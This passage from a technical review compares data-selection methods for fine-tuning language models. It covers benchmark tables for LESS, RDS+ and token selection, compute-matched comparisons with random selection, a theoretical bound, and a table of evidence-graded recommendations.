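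| Qwen-2.5-14B | 64.50 | 64.62 | 64.63 | 65.62 | 65.84 |

Loss works better than attention on the two smaller models but worse on the largest. Combining them works best on all three, but beats the better single signal by only 0.2 to 0.8 points. On the largest model, about four fifths of attention's gain over training on all tokens comes from one benchmark, TyDiQA.

Qin and colleagues point out a weakness of the loss term that may explain why combining it with attention helps. At the start of training, the current model and the pretrained model are identical, so the loss term can't distinguish between tokens and selection based on it is nearly random. Attention is informative from the first step. If this is the main reason the combination helps, attention should help most early in training. A developer could test that by removing attention from the selection score after the first few hundred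 updates.

A loss-only method can also avoid this problem by using a separate reference model already trained on good data. The best such baseline, TokenCleaning, scored 51.87, 59.14 and 64.87 on the three models. It beat attention alone on both Llama models and came within a point of attention and loss combined on all three. Adding attention to loss does seem to help, but its main benefit is saving the work of training a reference model.

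### Stronger base models

LESS became known for its results on Llama 2 models. Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *DATE-LM*, tested it on Llama-3.1-8B as part of a benchmark for data attribution, which traces a model's behavior to its training examples. For each target task, they selected a separate set of 10,000 examples from 200,000 in Tulu 3, a newer instruction collection. The compute column shows the total for scoring and training, relative to random selection.

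| Selection method | MMLU | GSM8K | BBH | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random (average of three) | 60.2 | 59.6 | 65.6 | 1× |
| BM25 | 59.5 | 60.2 | 62.5 | 1× |
| Last-token hidden state | 61.2 | 59.2 | 65.9 | 6× |
| RDS+ | 62.4 | 59.6 | 66.9 | 6× |
| Plain gradient cosine | 58.4 | 57.8 | 65.5 | 11× |
| LESS | 60.0 | 59.5 | 64.2 | 11× |

RDS+ beats the random average on MMLU and BBH and ties it on GSM8K. LESS falls slightly below the random average on all three tasks. BM25 has the best result on GSM8K, but only by 0.1 points over the best of the three random runs.

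The random runs differed by as much as 1.5 points on MMLU, so most of the gaps are hard to distinguish from noise. The clearest exception is RDS+ on MMLU, which scored 1.5 points above the best random run. LESS was also at a disadvantage because Jiao and colleagues used one warmup checkpoint instead of the usual four, a change that had lowered its accuracy in the original experiments.

The comparison gives every method the same number of examples but not the same compute. Scoring the pool with RDS+ takes 200,000 forward passes, while training on 10,000 examples for two epochs with LoRA takes the equivalent of about 40,000. Scoring and training together therefore take six times as much compute as training on a random selection. With that much compute, a developer could instead train on about 60,000 random examples, or 110,000 with the compute that LESS needs. A two-point lead over 10,000 random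 examples may disappear against these larger random sets.

Hidden-state similarity also did better than LESS at finding harmful data. Jiao and colleagues hid fewer than 100 unsafe examples among 10,000 harmless ones and measured how well each method ranked the unsafe ones first, on a scale where 1 is perfect. With Llama-3.1-8B, hidden-state similarity scored 0.99 and LESS scored 0.63. When the harmless data also included safe refusals of harmful requests, these scores fell to 0.59 and 0.37. Wildguard, a model built to recognize unsafe text, still scored 0.82, so both selection methods probably relied more on similarities in topic and style than on whether the response was safe.

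A base model that already does well on the target task limits what any selection method can achieve. In experiments by Qin and colleagues, Qwen-2.5-14B scored 79.8 on MMLU before fine-tuning and between 79.6 and 80.0 afterward, whichever token-selection method they used. On TyDiQA, where the same model started at 28.9, training on all tokens raised the score to 64.6, and selecting tokens by loss and attention raised it to 71.9. Developers can check the base model's performance on the target task before scoring any data.

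### Pools with millions of examples

Most selection experiments use no more than a few hundred thousand candidates. Ivison and colleagues compared random selection with perplexity, IFD, LESS, RDS+ and other methods on pools of up to 5.8 million candidates, selecting up to 2.5 million examples. Many methods did worse than random selection, and their results got worse as the pool grew.

A larger pool contains more useful examples, which should help a good method, but it also contains more examples that get a high score for the wrong reason. Suppose one example in 10,000 is garbled text with extremely high perplexity. A pool of 200,000 contains about 20 of these, which hardly affect a selected subset of 10,000. A pool of 5.8 million contains 580, which could make up almost 6% of a subset of the same size.

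RDS+ was the main exception and beat all the other selection methods across budgets. A model trained on the data it selected also outperformed Tulu 2, whose developers had chosen the data mixture by hand. Smaller models could select useful data too, though not as well as larger ones.

Ivison and colleagues found that when selecting hundreds of thousands to millions of examples, RDS+ beat random selection by an average of two points while using less total compute, including the compute for scoring. They argue that earlier studies used budgets too small to reveal this.

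A rough calculation supports their argument. Suppose a developer scores 5.8 million candidates with one forward pass each, then trains all the parameters of a model of the same size for two epochs. Training takes about as much compute as six forward passes per selected example.

| Selected examples | Forward passes to score | Forward passes to train | Random examples for the same total |
|---|---|---|---|
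| 10,000 | 5.8 million | 0.06 million | 980,000 |
| 500,000 | 5.8 million | 3 million | 1.5 million |
| 2.5 million | 5.8 million | 15 million | 3.5 million |

With a budget of 10,000, the selected examples are compared with almost a hundred times as many random ones, but at 2.5 million the ratio falls to 1.4. A smaller scoring model would lower the ratio at every budget, and Nayak and colleagues found that even a LESS model with 135 million parameters could select useful data for larger models.

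Better hidden-state methods may extend the advantage of RDS+. *On Representation Redundancy in Large-Scale Instruction Tuning Data Selection* (2026) introduces CRDS, which compresses hidden states before comparing them. CRDS selected 70,000 or 100,000 examples from a pool of two million to train Ling-mini-2.0. Over four benchmarks, the better version of CRDS beat RDS+ by 1.4 and 1.5 points and the full pool by 0.7 and 0.6. By these figures, RDS+ did slightly worse than training on the full pool. A random subset can sometimes beat the full pool too, so these results don't show that CRDS would beat a random 5% of it.

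### The case for random selection

Random selection requires no scoring, query set or warmup. It also preserves the variety of the pool, while a score can concentrate the selection on one source, length or format. Xia, Yu and colleagues repeated several methods that need no outside model, using two datasets with millions of examples. In *Rethinking Data Selection at Scale*, they conclude that random selection is "almost all you need" and argue that most selection methods suit only small pools.

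Experiments by Nayak and colleagues support a narrower version of this claim. Random selection usually did worse than targeted methods at budgets of 500 or 1,000 examples, but it caught up with many of them as the budget approached 10,000. The targeted methods may have run out of close matches while the random subset grew large enough to include some of every useful kind of example. This explanation is more likely than overlap between the random and selected subsets, which had few examples in common because even 10,000 examples is only 5% of the pool.

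Nayak and colleagues also derived a limit on how much better targeted selection can be. Let $S_{\text{rand}}$ be a random subset of $B$ examples and $S^*$ the subset of that size closest to the query set $Q$. With high probability, the difference in test loss satisfies

$$L_T(\theta_{S_{\text{rand}}}) - L_T(\theta_{S^*}) \le C\,\bigl[\,W_1(D, Q) + W_1(S^*, Q) + \Delta\, r(B)\,\bigr], \qquad r(B) = c_d B^{-1/d} + \sqrt{\ln(1/\delta)/(2B)}$$

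Here $d$ is the number of dimensions in which the method represents an example, $\Delta$ is the diameter of the pool $D$, and $\delta$ sets the probability that the bound fails. $C$ and $c_d$ are constants, and $W_1$ is again the Wasserstein distance. Both parts of $r(B)$ shrink as the budget grows, which fits with random selection catching up. The term $W_1(D, Q)$ is small when the whole pool resembles the queries, as with MathInstruct, so selection can help less.

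However, the theorem explains little about how fast random selection catches up, and the measured results are better evidence. With $d$ at 8,192, the length of a LESS vector, raising the budget from 500 to 10,000 reduces $B^{-1/d}$ by only 0.04%. If the examples varied along only ten dimensions, it would fall by 26%. The proof also assumes a strongly convex training loss, which language models do not have.

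The strongest evidence against random selection comes from targeted tests with small budgets. For example, Llama-2-7B did better on GSM8K after training on 1% of the general pool chosen by TRIM than on 5% chosen at random. If few examples in the pool suit the task, a small random sample will contain very few of them.

Ivison and colleagues also found that most selection methods are not worth using on very large pools, but RDS+ beat random selection there when it had a query set. The evidence for random selection is therefore strongest when the developer has a large, varied pool and no particular target.

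### Which choice the evidence supports

The recommendations below assume that the base model can still improve on the task. None of the conditions qualifies as "strong", which would require consistent results from several teams on current models.

| Condition | Better-supported choice | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Small budget, known target, mixed pool, weak base model | TRIM or LESS | Moderate: several teams found gains for LESS, but only its inventors have tested TRIM, and most results use Llama-2-7B |
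| Budget of about 10,000, known target, stronger base model | RDS+, checked against several random subsets | Weak to moderate: Jiao and colleagues found gains on two of three tasks, and rankings change with the pool |
| Large share of a specialized pool that matches the task | S2L or perplexity | Moderate: loss-based scores came close to or matched internal ones in two studies |
| Small budget, no query set, general instruction data | IFD with a small scoring model | Moderate against random selection, weak against gradient signal-to-noise |
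| About 1,000 query examples, with low target loss as the aim | Train on Validation | Moderate for loss: ten runs per experiment by one team, with no accuracy results for instruction tuning |
| Selecting tokens within examples | Loss and attention together | Weak to moderate: consistent on three models, but with small gains over the better single signal |
| Hundreds of thousands of examples or more, known targets | RDS+ | Moderate: one large study that also counted compute |
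| Hundreds of thousands of examples or more, no target | Random selection | Moderate: few methods have shown a reliable advantage at this scale |
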